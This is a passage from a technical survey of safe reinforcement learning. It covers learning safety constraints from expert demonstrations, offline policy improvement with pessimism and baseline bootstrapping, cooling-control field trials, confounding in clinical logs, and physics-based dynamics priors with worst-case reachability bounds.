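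Scobee and Sastry point out that, without further restrictions, the constraints that best fit the demonstrations always forbid everything that no expert did. They therefore add one constraint at a time, starting with the one that improves the fit most, and stop when the next would improve it by less than a chosen threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another option, which is to penalize the size of the forbidden set.

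In their experiments, the algorithm missed some real constraints and inferred others that didn't exist. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so an agent would hardly ever have made that move even if it were allowed, but a learner with a different goal might. In another experiment, sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm marked only some of the obstacle's squares as forbidden, and it also marked three squares that were free. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle and probably more free floor.

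For a zero-violation method, the serious error is leaving a dangerous square unmarked. Scobee and Sastry prove that their step-by-step search forbids paths whose total probability, under the unconstrained model, is at least 63% of the total for the paths that the best combination of equally many constraints would forbid. This guarantee is about how well the constraints explain behaviour, and it doesn't limit the dangers the search can miss.

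The calculation also needs the expert's true reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. For example, people who walk around a lawn may be keeping their shoes dry rather than obeying a rule. If even one person crosses the lawn, this rules out the lawn as a possible constraint. The method therefore needs demonstrations without violations, but logs of everyday operation usually contain some.

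More varied demonstrations help with the ambiguity. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) combines demonstrations from experts who pursue different tasks under the same constraint. If people with destinations on every side of a lawn all walk around it, inconvenience is unlikely to be the reason. But adding tasks doesn't help with a place that none of the tasks gives anyone a reason to visit. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) trades caution against higher-reward paths that may contain unsafe steps. That may be a sensible compromise, but the method doesn't guarantee zero violations.

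### Averages of safe experts

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, infer which policies must be safe from the experts' safe policies, without needing to know the experts' rewards. They count a policy as safe if its expected total cost stays within a limit.

They summarize each expert policy $\pi_i$ by its expected totals $\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)$ of certain features, such as time spent speeding or time spent close to another car. They assume that the true cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. Any policy $\pi$ whose totals are a weighted average of the experts' totals then satisfies

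$$\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_i) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; J_c(\pi)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,J_c(\pi_i)\le d, \qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\lambda_i=1 .$$

Suppose one driver speeds for 4 minutes per trip and never follows closely, while another never speeds but follows closely for 4 minutes. If both drivers are within the budget, so is a policy with 2 minutes of each. A policy with 3 minutes of each might exceed the budget, so it is outside the safe set. A policy with 1 minute of each is also outside the set, because the method doesn't assume that less of a feature is safer.

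Lindner and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone can't guarantee a larger set, even though this one looks overcautious. For any policy outside it, some possible limits would make that policy unsafe and every expert's behaviour optimal. The proof formalises the difficulty with the lawn, that safe behaviour alone doesn't show whether an untried option is dangerous or just unattractive.

The guarantee holds at every step only if the experts incur no cost at all. It also assumes that the feature totals are known exactly. If they are estimated from recorded trips, a policy may exceed the budget by a small amount $\epsilon$, and halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many recordings.

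In simulated grid worlds, the method always returned safe policies, while every method that explained the experts' behavior by rewards alone produced unsafe ones. At a simulated road intersection, it needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When the safe set was small, the optimizer sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection. The optimizer found its policies largely by random trial in the simulator, so the guarantee covers only the final policy, not the search. On a real road, that search would need a simulator or a model.

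### The expert's machine is in the data

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inverse constraint learning can recover the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, instead of the set where failure has already happened. For example, an expert driver who must not hit a tree also stays out of every state from which a crash is unavoidable. The expert would drive the same way if the rule forbade all those states, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish the two rules.

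The theorem assumes a perfect algorithm and an expert who at least occasionally visits every state from which safety is still possible. The unvisited states are then exactly the doomed ones, from which failure is unavoidable. In a simulation, Qadri and colleagues trained expert policies for an agile and a sluggish car to drive around a circular obstacle, with about 200 pairs of start and goal. The inferred forbidden region was larger for the sluggish car and resembled the set of doomed states they had computed separately. They attribute the errors to places the experts rarely visited. Human experts would probably leave bigger gaps.

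Inferring the doomed set is useful for a learner on the same machine, since everything outside that set is the largest safe set the learner could have. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) combines this kind of inference with barrier functions. Using the inferred constraint on a different machine causes problems.

Suppose the expert's car brakes at 8 m/s² and the learner's at 4 m/s², and neither can steer around the obstacle. From 20 m/s, the expert's car needs 25 metres to stop and the learner's needs 50. The constraint inferred from the expert forbids 20 m/s only within 25 metres of the obstacle, so it permits that speed at 30 metres, where the learner's car can no longer avoid a crash.

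Whether the crash happens depends on how the designer uses the constraint. Qadri and colleagues analyse a learner that plans with its own dynamics and must stay out of the forbidden region for the whole drive. It would start braking at 50 metres, because braking any later would take it into the forbidden region further on. But a monitor that only checks whether the present state is forbidden would let the car pass the 50-metre mark at full speed. So a constraint from a more capable machine is safe to use on a weaker one only with an accurate model of the weaker machine.

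Borrowing a constraint in the other direction reduces the learner's performance. If the expert has the weak brakes, the learner has to stay 50 metres away at that speed when 25 would be enough. On a narrow course, the borrowed constraint may leave no permitted route.

In simulated traffic, Lindner and colleagues inferred constraints among defensive drivers, and the policies they then found among aggressive drivers were still safe. The constraints probably transferred because their features included crashes, speed and leaving the road, and a limit on crashes means the same in any traffic. Qadri and colleagues instead inferred their constraint from raw positions and headings, and they suggest that features independent of the dynamics might transfer better. Someone still has to choose features that cover every danger, and the learner has to predict its own totals for those features under the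 new conditions.

Qadri and colleagues also propose to collect demonstrations on several machines, infer a constraint from each, and forbid only the states that every one of these constraints forbids. The combined constraint should come close to the obstacle itself. Combining constraints this way also makes a missed danger more harmful, because if any one of them wrongly permits a state, the combined constraint permits it too.

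### Recoveries and failures

A skilled expert rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. Suppose a driver never strays more than 20 centimetres from the middle of the lane, and a program imitates the driver with a small steering error that moves the car sideways by 10 centimetres per second. After ten seconds the car is a metre off centre, and the program has no example of what to do there. Imitation is therefore a doubtful source for a safe baseline, because a baseline is most needed in the states an expert avoids.

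Designers can ask experts for the missing examples. Robey and colleagues advise that experts should show how to move away from the unsafe set, because a function fitted to such actions meets the barrier condition by a wider margin. In their two-dimensional test, they added paths that started near either edge of the ring and moved back towards its middle. To record such a recovery on a real machine, someone first has to bring the machine to the edge of the safe set. This carries little risk for a car on an empty test track but is dangerous for an aircraft near the ground. People can show recoveries in a simulator at no risk, as the players of the browser game did, but those recoveries may not work on the real machine if the simulator is inaccurate.

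A person can also step in while the program learns. Thananjeyan describes an algorithm that requests human intervention when the policy is uncertain, with experiments on a physical robot handling fabric. These corrections start from states that the learner reaches but an expert working alone would seldom visit. However, the algorithm doesn't request help when the policy is confident but wrong. The person also needs time to respond. A late correction does little harm when a robot is handling fabric, but in a car the delay puts passengers and bystanders at risk.

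Demonstrations can yield some unsafe examples without anyone causing a failure. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) uses a computer to search for paths that would have served the expert better than the one taken. If the expert was close to optimal, each of those paths must break the unknown safety rule somewhere, though it may be unclear where. This reasoning fails if the expert was merely slow, because every faster path then looks unsafe.

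Real failures show more clearly what is unsafe. Thananjeyan uses past failures to estimate how likely a robot is to act unsafely from a given state, and the robot switches to a recovery policy when the estimate is too high. A laboratory can produce such data by letting a robot arm knock over cheap objects. Doctors can't harm patients on purpose to label a dose as unsafe, so their examples come from patients already harmed by treatment. A learner that starts from such data can record zero violations during its own training because the count excludes those in the data.

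## How far can logged data replace a trusted model or controller?

Many systems have no expert whose actions are worth recording, but most keep logs. A building's control system stores temperatures and valve positions every few minutes, and a hospital stores doses and blood tests. Each entry contains a state, an action, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state.

Offline reinforcement learning computes a policy from a log without operating the machine. If the policy meets the safety budget, a learner can use it as a safe baseline without anyone having to write a controller or a physics model. The budget applies to expected total cost, while the limits in the cooling trials described below apply at every step.

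A log shows the results only of actions that somebody tried. A program that looks for better actions has to predict the results of untried ones, and it tends to pick actions whose predicted results are too good. Suppose a hundred untried settings all have a true cost of 5, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of the hundred predictions will be about 2.5 on average. The program will pick that setting, and the actual cost will be about twice the predicted cost.

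### Raising the cost where data are thin

Pessimism corrects for this by making an action look worse the less the log supports it. *MOPO* (2020) does so in four steps.

1. Train several neural networks (an ensemble) on the log to predict the next state and the reward.
2. For each state and action, compute an uncertainty $u(s,a)$ from the networks' predictions.
3. Replace the predicted reward with $\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.
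4. Train a policy on the penalized reward, entirely inside the learned model.

For a safety budget, the designer can raise the predicted cost $\hat c$ in the same way. Write $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ for an average over runs inside the model. If $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere, and $\lambda$ is large enough to cover the future cost that such an error could cause, then

$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(\hat c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

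So a policy whose penalized cost is at most $d$ in the model also meets the budget on the machine.

Suppose each episode is a single step and $d = 0.05$. Setting A appears thousands of times in the log, with a predicted cost of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.01. Setting B appears three times, with a predicted cost of 0 and a penalty of 0.08. B has the lower predicted cost, but adding the penalties gives 0.03 for A and 0.08 for B, so only A is within the limit $d$.

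According to MOPO's main theorem, the learned policy does about as well as any policy that stays where $u$ is small. The program can therefore combine several good ways of running the machine if the log covers them, but it has few options if the log covers only one.

The theorem needs an upper bound on the model's error, which logged data doesn't provide. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that MOPO in practice uses a heuristic based on the ensemble instead. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is typically the disagreement between the networks. But networks trained on the same log can make the same mistake, which leaves $u$ small even though the error is large. SafeOpt's norm bound has the same problem. Pessimism can still be useful without the proof, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model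 Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train controllers for real robots.

### Copying the old policy where counts are low

A designer who has the policy that produced the log can avoid estimating the model's error. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that counts how often each action occurs in each state in the log. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy copies the old policy's probability of taking that action. The remaining probability in that state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

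Take a state that occurs 100 times in the log, with a threshold of 10.

| Action | Count | Old policy | Estimated return | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60% | 5.0 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30 | 30% | 5.6 | 90% | 97% |
| C | 7 | 7% | 3.0 | 7% | 0% |
| D | 3 | 3% | 9.0 | 3% | 3% |

A program that trusted the estimates would always choose D, based on three entries. SPIBB moves 60% of the choices from A to B, for a gain of $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. If D damages the machine, the gain is still 0.36, because the new policy chooses D as often as the old one did. The looser variant may lower the probability of a rarely tried action but never raise it, so it drops C. Laroche and colleagues found that it did better in most of their tests, although their safety proof doesn't cover it.

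For the standard version they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected return is at most $\zeta$ below the old policy's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,2^{|\mathcal{X}|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \hat\Delta .$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\hat\Delta$ is the improvement predicted from the log.

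The bound is very loose. One of Laroche and colleagues' tests was a grid world with 25 states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and a maximum return of 1. With a threshold of 20 and $\delta = 5\%$, the first term is about 128, which is too large to constrain returns between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million. Their reported performance curves use thresholds between 5 and 20, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) chooses 10 as the best compromise.

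SPIBB still did well in simulation. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid-world experiment 100,000 times with fresh logs. Ordinary offline learning fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from large logs, because some state-action pairs occurred only once or twice. With the looser variant of SPIBB, even the worst 1% of runs averaged better than the old policy. In a simulated helicopter task, the ordinary algorithm did worse than the old policy on average, while SPIBB with a threshold of at least 8 improved on it even in the worst 10% of runs.

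The guarantee compares the new policy with the old one, so it provides safety only if the old one was safe. To keep expected cost within a budget $d$, a designer can treat cost as negative return. The old policy's expected cost must then be at least $\zeta$ below $d$, the same kind of margin as the $\kappa$ that Huang and colleagues require.

SPIBB also cannot improve on an old controller that always takes the same action in a given state. Every other action then has a count of zero in the logged data and a probability of zero under the old controller, so the new policy is the same as the old one. Rule-based industrial controllers often behave like this.

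### Why a well-run plant leaves a poor log

If a server room warms by $h$ degrees per step and cools by $u$ degrees when the fans run at speed $u$, a perfect controller sets $u = h$ every time, so the temperature never changes. The log then contains many fan speeds, all followed by the same temperature. A model fitted to fan speed and temperature alone will predict that the fans have no effect.

Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, faced a version of this problem when they set out to control the many dozens of air-handling units on the server floor of a large Google data centre. Each unit had a fan and a water valve. Local PID controllers, which adjust a control according to the gap between a reading and its target, already kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees above the incoming water. A model trained on their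 log could learn that fixed difference without learning what the fans and valves do.

Lazic and colleagues therefore collected new data. For three hours, every fan and valve followed a random walk,

$$u_{t+1} = \max\big(u_{\min},\, \min(u_{\max},\, u_t + v_t)\big), \qquad v_t \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta).$$

The range from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$ came from the historical data, and the step limit $\Delta$ protected the hardware from sudden changes. So although the log was a poor source for a dynamics prior, it did supply an initial safe set. That set is weaker than it looks, because each range covers only one control. Every fan may have run at its minimum at some point without all of them ever having done so at once. Dozens of independent random walks are unlikely to reach that combination, but the ranges allow it.

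They then trained the same kind of linear model on different data and let each version control the floor for about a day.

| Training data | Average cost of fan power and water | Share of readings close to both targets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 110.2 | 85.8% |
| A week of logs from the PID controllers | 117.9 | 77.2% |
| 3 hours of always taking the apparently best action | 140.4 | 87.9% |

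The costs cover only readings close to the temperature and air pressure targets. The week of logs contained 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration, but cooling the floor with the model trained on those logs cost 7% more and held the targets less well. The model was still useful, since it kept the floor near its targets most of the time. The controller that always took the apparently best action cost the most, even when Lazic and colleagues compared periods with similar water temperatures and server loads.

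The model learned from exploration cut the average dollar cost by 6% compared with the PID controllers at the same temperature targets, and by about 9% when it directly controlled the air in front of the servers. These figures come from about a day of operation per version, and Lazic and colleagues say a precise estimate would need longer experiments.

### Two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, had the same problem at a university and at a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. Their historical data covered less than a year, during which a fixed set of rules controlled the cooling, and many of the actions never varied.

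The model they trained predicted the log well, but its predictions often didn't depend on the actions at all. They discovered this by changing one action at a time, for instance raising a chiller's temperature setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what cooling experts expected. Ordinary accuracy scores had not revealed the problem, and pessimism wouldn't have either. If every network in an ensemble ignores the action, their disagreement doesn't depend on it, so an untried setting gets no larger penalty than a familiar one.

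Choosing the model's inputs by hand helped, but the model still couldn't learn how the number of running water pumps affects energy use. Luo and colleagues finally trained only on data from their agent's exploration and left out the old log, which was about ten times larger.

The agent acted every five minutes. It generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied 59 limits on the actions themselves, and ten networks predicted the energy use and 24 constrained sensor readings for each. For a reading with upper limit $u_{\lim}$, it discarded every candidate with

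$$\mu + \sigma > u_{\lim},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. From the rest it usually took the action with the lowest predicted energy plus $\sigma$. In 5% of steps it explored, which meant subtracting $\sigma$ so that uncertain actions looked attractive. The constraint check stayed pessimistic in those steps too.

The old rule-based controller remained available as a fallback throughout. The agent could take control only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old rules if the agent violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either side could also switch the agent off by hand. The building's own safety checks could alter an action before it reached the equipment, and a hand-written rule chose how many chillers to run.

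In each building, the agent and the old rules controlled the plant on alternate days over three months. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. It kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Some small violations were acceptable, and only the limits on actions were guaranteed to hold. Exploration is fairly low-risk in cooling because a slightly warm room does little harm for a few minutes.

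Even listing the constraints took a lot of work, because the facility managers could recognise a violation but had never had to write down every constraint in advance. Several times the old controller took actions that the agent's constraints forbade, and the engineers relaxed those constraints. Old logs also lose value as the plant changes. Chillers perform worse as they get dirty and suddenly improve after cleaning, and sensors drift until somebody recalibrates them.

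*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this work as two live field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. More deployments have followed, but the public evidence for them is weaker. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from offline learning in a working data centre. Phaidra (2026), which sells cooling software, announced in a press release that it had tested a learning agent on liquid-cooled AI servers in live use. It claims that temperature overshoots after sudden jumps in load were 75–80% smaller than with well-tuned PID controllers. The press release doesn't explain what data the agent learned from before it took control.

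*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments hasn't kept pace with the algorithms. *From Data to Valves* (2026) also reports few real deployments in building control, most of which use policies trained offline and updated from the cloud. The paper's controller learns on the device from the building's data, inside a fixed safety envelope. A nightly update uses what the paper calls behaviour anchoring, which presumably keeps the new policy close to recorded behaviour, as SPIBB does.

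### Logs with too few failures

Like expert demonstrations, logs from well-run systems contain few violations. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) varied the share of safe and unsafe data in a simulated log to test how this affects a learner. The learned policy was aggressive when the data was mostly safe, with high rewards and frequent violations, and overcautious when the data was mostly unsafe. They attribute this to the learned model, which predicts costs poorly when the log is unbalanced.

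FOSP trains a policy offline from camera images and then improves it on the real task. During offline training, it judges actions mainly by those in the log and estimates the probability that a policy will reach an unsafe state. During fine-tuning, it keeps the offline policy fixed alongside a new one and chooses between their proposed actions by estimated reward and cost. The formal constraint is on expected total cost.

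In five simulated navigation tasks, the average cost per episode fell from 7.6 after offline training to 0.54 after fine-tuning. The logs for these tasks came in equal parts from safe, unsafe and random policies. Collecting such a mixture is risk-free in a simulator but not in a working plant.

Cao and colleagues also trained a Franka robot arm to reach a target without touching obstacles, using a log that included demonstrations, violations and failed attempts. They tested the arm 20 times on each of three tasks with obstacles and targets that weren't in the log.

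| Stage | Reached the target | Hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| After offline training only | 20–40% | 50–60% |
| During fine-tuning | 35–45% | 40–45% |
| After fine-tuning | 50–65% | 20–30% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the offline policy was not a safe baseline for these tasks, since it hit something in at least half of the trials. Cao and colleagues describe FOSP as fine-tuning with nearly zero violations, which fits the simulation results much better than the results on the arm. The tasks were deliberately unfamiliar, so the offline policy would presumably do better around obstacles that appear in its log. Four collisions in twenty trials are also compatible with a true collision rate from about 6% to 44%.

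### When the log omits the reason

In the server-room example, the model was wrong because it had no data on the heat load, which determined both the fan speed and the temperature. Engineers can add a sensor for that, but doctors often act on things that nobody records, such as how a patient looks.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 intensive-care patients with identical records, half are much sicker than the rest. Doctors can see this at the bedside, and they give most of the sicker patients a drug that lowers the death rate in both groups.

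| | Got the drug | Died | Didn't get it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker (500) | 450 | 180 (40%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Less sick (500) | 50 | 2 (4%) | 450 | 36 (8%) |
| In the log | 500 | 182 (36%) | 500 | 66 (13%) |

The log contains only the bottom row, so the drug appears to be deadly. A program trained on the log would learn never to give the drug and would predict 132 deaths per 1,000 patients. But 340 would actually die, compared with 248 under the doctors.

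Neither pessimism nor SPIBB prevents this error, and a larger log would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Both choices have 500 entries, which is far above any practical threshold, and networks trained on that much data will agree with each other.

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from such records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the AI Clinician recommends.

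Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, warn that hidden causes can make such informal comparisons misleading. The harmful policy in the table would pass the same test. Among patients whose doctors withheld the drug, as the policy recommends, 13% died, compared with 36% of the others. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) questioned the AI Clinician itself by examining the treatments it suggests for individual patients. The mortality comparison can't show that the AI Clinician's advice is safe, though none of this proves that the advice is harmful.

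Random exploration solved the problem in the data centre because a random number doesn't depend on how hot the servers are. A hospital can do the same only among treatments that doctors consider equally defensible, which means running a clinical trial. Without one, an analyst has to assume a limit on how strongly unrecorded information influenced the doctors. In the table, the odds of getting the drug were 81 times higher for the sicker patients. An analyst who assumed they were at most twice as high would still conclude that the drug kills. The log can't supply this limit, so it is also prior knowledge and has to come from people who know how the doctors made their decisions.

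## How does a physics model become a dynamics prior with an error bound?

A log contains results only for actions that someone tried, but a physics model can predict the results of many others. An engineer who knows a drone's weight and the thrust of its motors can predict how it will accelerate at full thrust before anyone has tried it. The prediction will be a little wrong, so a learner that must respect a limit at every step needs a bound on the error.

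### Known physics and an unknown remainder

Engineers usually write the dynamics as a formula they trust plus a remainder they don't know. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues do this for a quadrotor moving up and down in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. The drone's vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared, is

$$\dot v = k_T u + k_0 - 9.8 + d(x), \qquad d(x) \in \hat{\mathcal{D}}(x).$$

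Here $u$ is the thrust command, from 0 to 1. The team found the constants $k_T$ and $k_0$ by running the motors with the drone on a scale and recording how much the reading dropped. The remainder $d(x)$ represents every force the formula leaves out. It depends on the state $x$ (height and vertical speed), and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x)$ is an interval that should contain $d(x)$.

Physics also limits which parts of the model can be wrong. Height changes at exactly the vertical speed, so only the acceleration needs a remainder. A neural network fitted to logged data could have errors in both the rate of height change and the acceleration.

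### Choosing the interval

Designers often start with a tolerance they can justify on engineering grounds. Fisac and colleagues began with ±1.5 m/s² for one drone and ±2 m/s² for a lighter one. In *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026), the bound on how fast a disturbance can change may come from physical rate limits, which are easier to justify than a judgement. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) assumes that a generous outer set is given, then learns a smaller one from data during operation.

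Engineers can also measure the error in tests and use the largest value plus a margin. If the next run resembles $n$ earlier ones, the chance that its largest error exceeds all of theirs is at most $1/(n+1)$, as with the motors. Bounds on single steps can be combined to cover a whole run by dividing the permitted failure probability among the steps, an approach that *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) considers. Dividing 5% among 100 steps leaves 0.05% for each, which takes 1,999 test runs. If engineers record only the largest error in each run, 19 runs are enough for the same 5%, but the bound is usually wider. Both methods describe typical runs. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a set built from sampled runs can cover a future run with the stated probability and still be far from the set of everything the machine could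 do.

Set-membership identification assumes a hard limit on the disturbance and discards every model that the data contradict. Suppose the strength $b$ of the tank's valve is somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t + d_t, \qquad |d_t| \le 0.1 .$$

The learner sets $u = 0.4$ and the level rises by 0.36. If the disturbance is assumed to be at most 0.1, $0.4b$ must lie between 0.26 and 0.46, so $b$ is between 0.65 and 1.15. The learner then sets $u = -0.8$ and the level falls by 0.72, which narrows the range for $b$ to between 0.775 and 1.025. Larger settings give narrower intervals because the width of each new interval is $0.2/|u|$. But if the true disturbance can reach 0.12, the first reading could have come from a valve with $b = 1.2$, which the method has ruled out.

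Fisac and colleagues use a Gaussian process. They subtract the predicted acceleration from the observed one, treat the difference as a reading of $d(x)$, and set

$$\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x) = [\,\bar d(x) - z\,\sigma(x),\; \bar d(x) + z\,\sigma(x)\,],$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The interval is narrow where the drone has flown and wider elsewhere. The 95% applies to each state separately, and only if the Gaussian process describes the remainder well. A guarantee for all states at once would need something like SafeOpt's norm bound.

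### A game against the worst disturbance

Robust reachability turns the interval into a safe set. It treats control as a game in which the controller tries to avoid failure and an opponent chooses the remainder, anywhere within its interval, to do the most harm. Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance to the nearest failure, with negative values in failure states, and let $f(x,u,d)$ be the next state. In discrete time, the calculation starts from $V_0 = \ell$ and repeats

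$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_u \min_{d\in\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x)} V_k\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

$V_k(x)$ is the closest the machine will come to failure within $k$ steps of starting at $x$ if the controller and the disturbance both act optimally. Once the values stop changing as $k$ grows, the states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the safe set. Fisac and colleagues solve a continuous-time version, in which the learner may do anything while $V(x) > 0$ and a safety controller takes over when $V(x)$ reaches 0.

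The game has a simple solution for a car approaching an obstacle. The car's deceleration at full braking is $8 - d$ metres per second squared, where an engineer vouches that $d$ lies between 0 and $D$. The opponent always picks $d = D$, so at speed $v$ the safe set contains every gap of at least $v^2 / (2(8-D))$. In the table, the car travels at 20 m/s and actually brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 33.3 metres to stop.

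| Assumed worst shortfall $D$ | Deceleration assumed | Smallest certified gap | What happens at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 m/s² | 25 m | Hits the obstacle at 10 m/s |
| 1 | 7 m/s² | 28.6 m | Hits it at 7.6 m/s |
| 2 | 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | Just stops |
| 4 | 4 m/s² | 50 m | Stops with 16.7 m to spare |

With $D = 0$, the calculation wrongly certifies every gap between 25 and 33.3 metres as safe. The mathematics is correct in every row, so checking the proof won't reveal the mistake. The cautious bound in the last row prevents the crash but leaves a lot of road unused. If every car in a lane kept a 50-metre gap at this speed, 1,440 cars an hour could pass, compared with 2,160 at 33.3 metres, ignoring the length of the cars.

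Trains make the same trade in daily service. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), an on-board computer predicts the stopping distance several times a second and applies the emergency brake if the driver leaves it too late. ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), from the European Union's railway agency, explains how the nominal deceleration $A$ becomes a safe one:

$$A_{\text{safe}} = A \cdot K_{\text{dry}} \cdot \big(K_{\text{wet}} + m\,(1-K_{\text{wet}})\big).$$

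The factor $K_{\text{dry}}$ allows for variation in the brakes on dry rails, and engineers can calculate it by simulating many combinations of brake parts. $K_{\text{wet}}$ comes from field tests with reduced grip, because braking on wet rails is still "extremely difficult to model". The train's operator supplies both factors. The track manager chooses how much confidence to require on dry rails and sets $m$, which is 0 if the rails may be wet.

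In ERA's example of a high-speed train, $K_{\text{dry}}$ is about 0.8 and $K_{\text{wet}}$ is 0.893, so the computer calculates braking with roughly 71% of the nominal deceleration. The dry factor is meant to fail in only one emergency stop in a billion. Confirming that rate with real braking tests would take about three billion stops without a failure, which is impractical, so the figure depends on the simulation's assumptions.

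More detailed knowledge of a train's brakes shortens the stopping distance the computer must allow. ERA calculates this distance for a three-coach train at 160 km/h, from the first signal to the driver until the train stops. It is 2,107 metres with a detailed braking profile, but 2,464 metres if the calculation uses only an overall braking percentage. The longer distance means longer gaps between trains.

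### Leaving states out of the model

Reachability takes a lot of computation for anything more complicated than the car. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. The quadrotor calculation took about two seconds because a separate on-board controller handled sideways motion, so the only variables left were height and vertical speed. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly, though larger systems can sometimes be split into parts that interact weakly.

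Designers often simplify a model this way, and whatever they leave out becomes part of the remainder. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much safety this can cost. They train a policy on a drone model that takes up any commanded tilt instantly. On the full model, a separate controller has to bring the drone to that tilt. If the policy stays safe for a whole run of the simplified model with probability at least $1-\delta$, then on the full model this probability is at least

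$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta R).$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial tilt error, $\alpha$ the share of the error that can remain after each step, and $\beta$ the error added per unit of change in the command. $R$ bounds the total change in the command over the run, and $L$ measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's path. With $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 0.1$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, $e_0 = 0$ and $R = 0.2$, the bound is 95.5%. If the policy changes its command ten times as much, the bound falls to 77.5%, so the learner's behaviour affects how good the model is.

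In simulation, Rabiei and colleagues sent the drone to a target at the edge of the permitted region, from 100 starting points for each tilt controller. Violations occurred only with slow, poorly damped controllers. They assume the simplified model is exact once the tilt is right, so their analysis doesn't cover wind or errors in the drone's weight.

### Planning inside a tube

Tube-based predictive control plans one path with the formula alone, instead of computing a value for every state. It then adds a controller that pulls the machine back towards the path, and calculates how far the machine can stray. This band around the path is called the tube, and all of it must stay within the limits.

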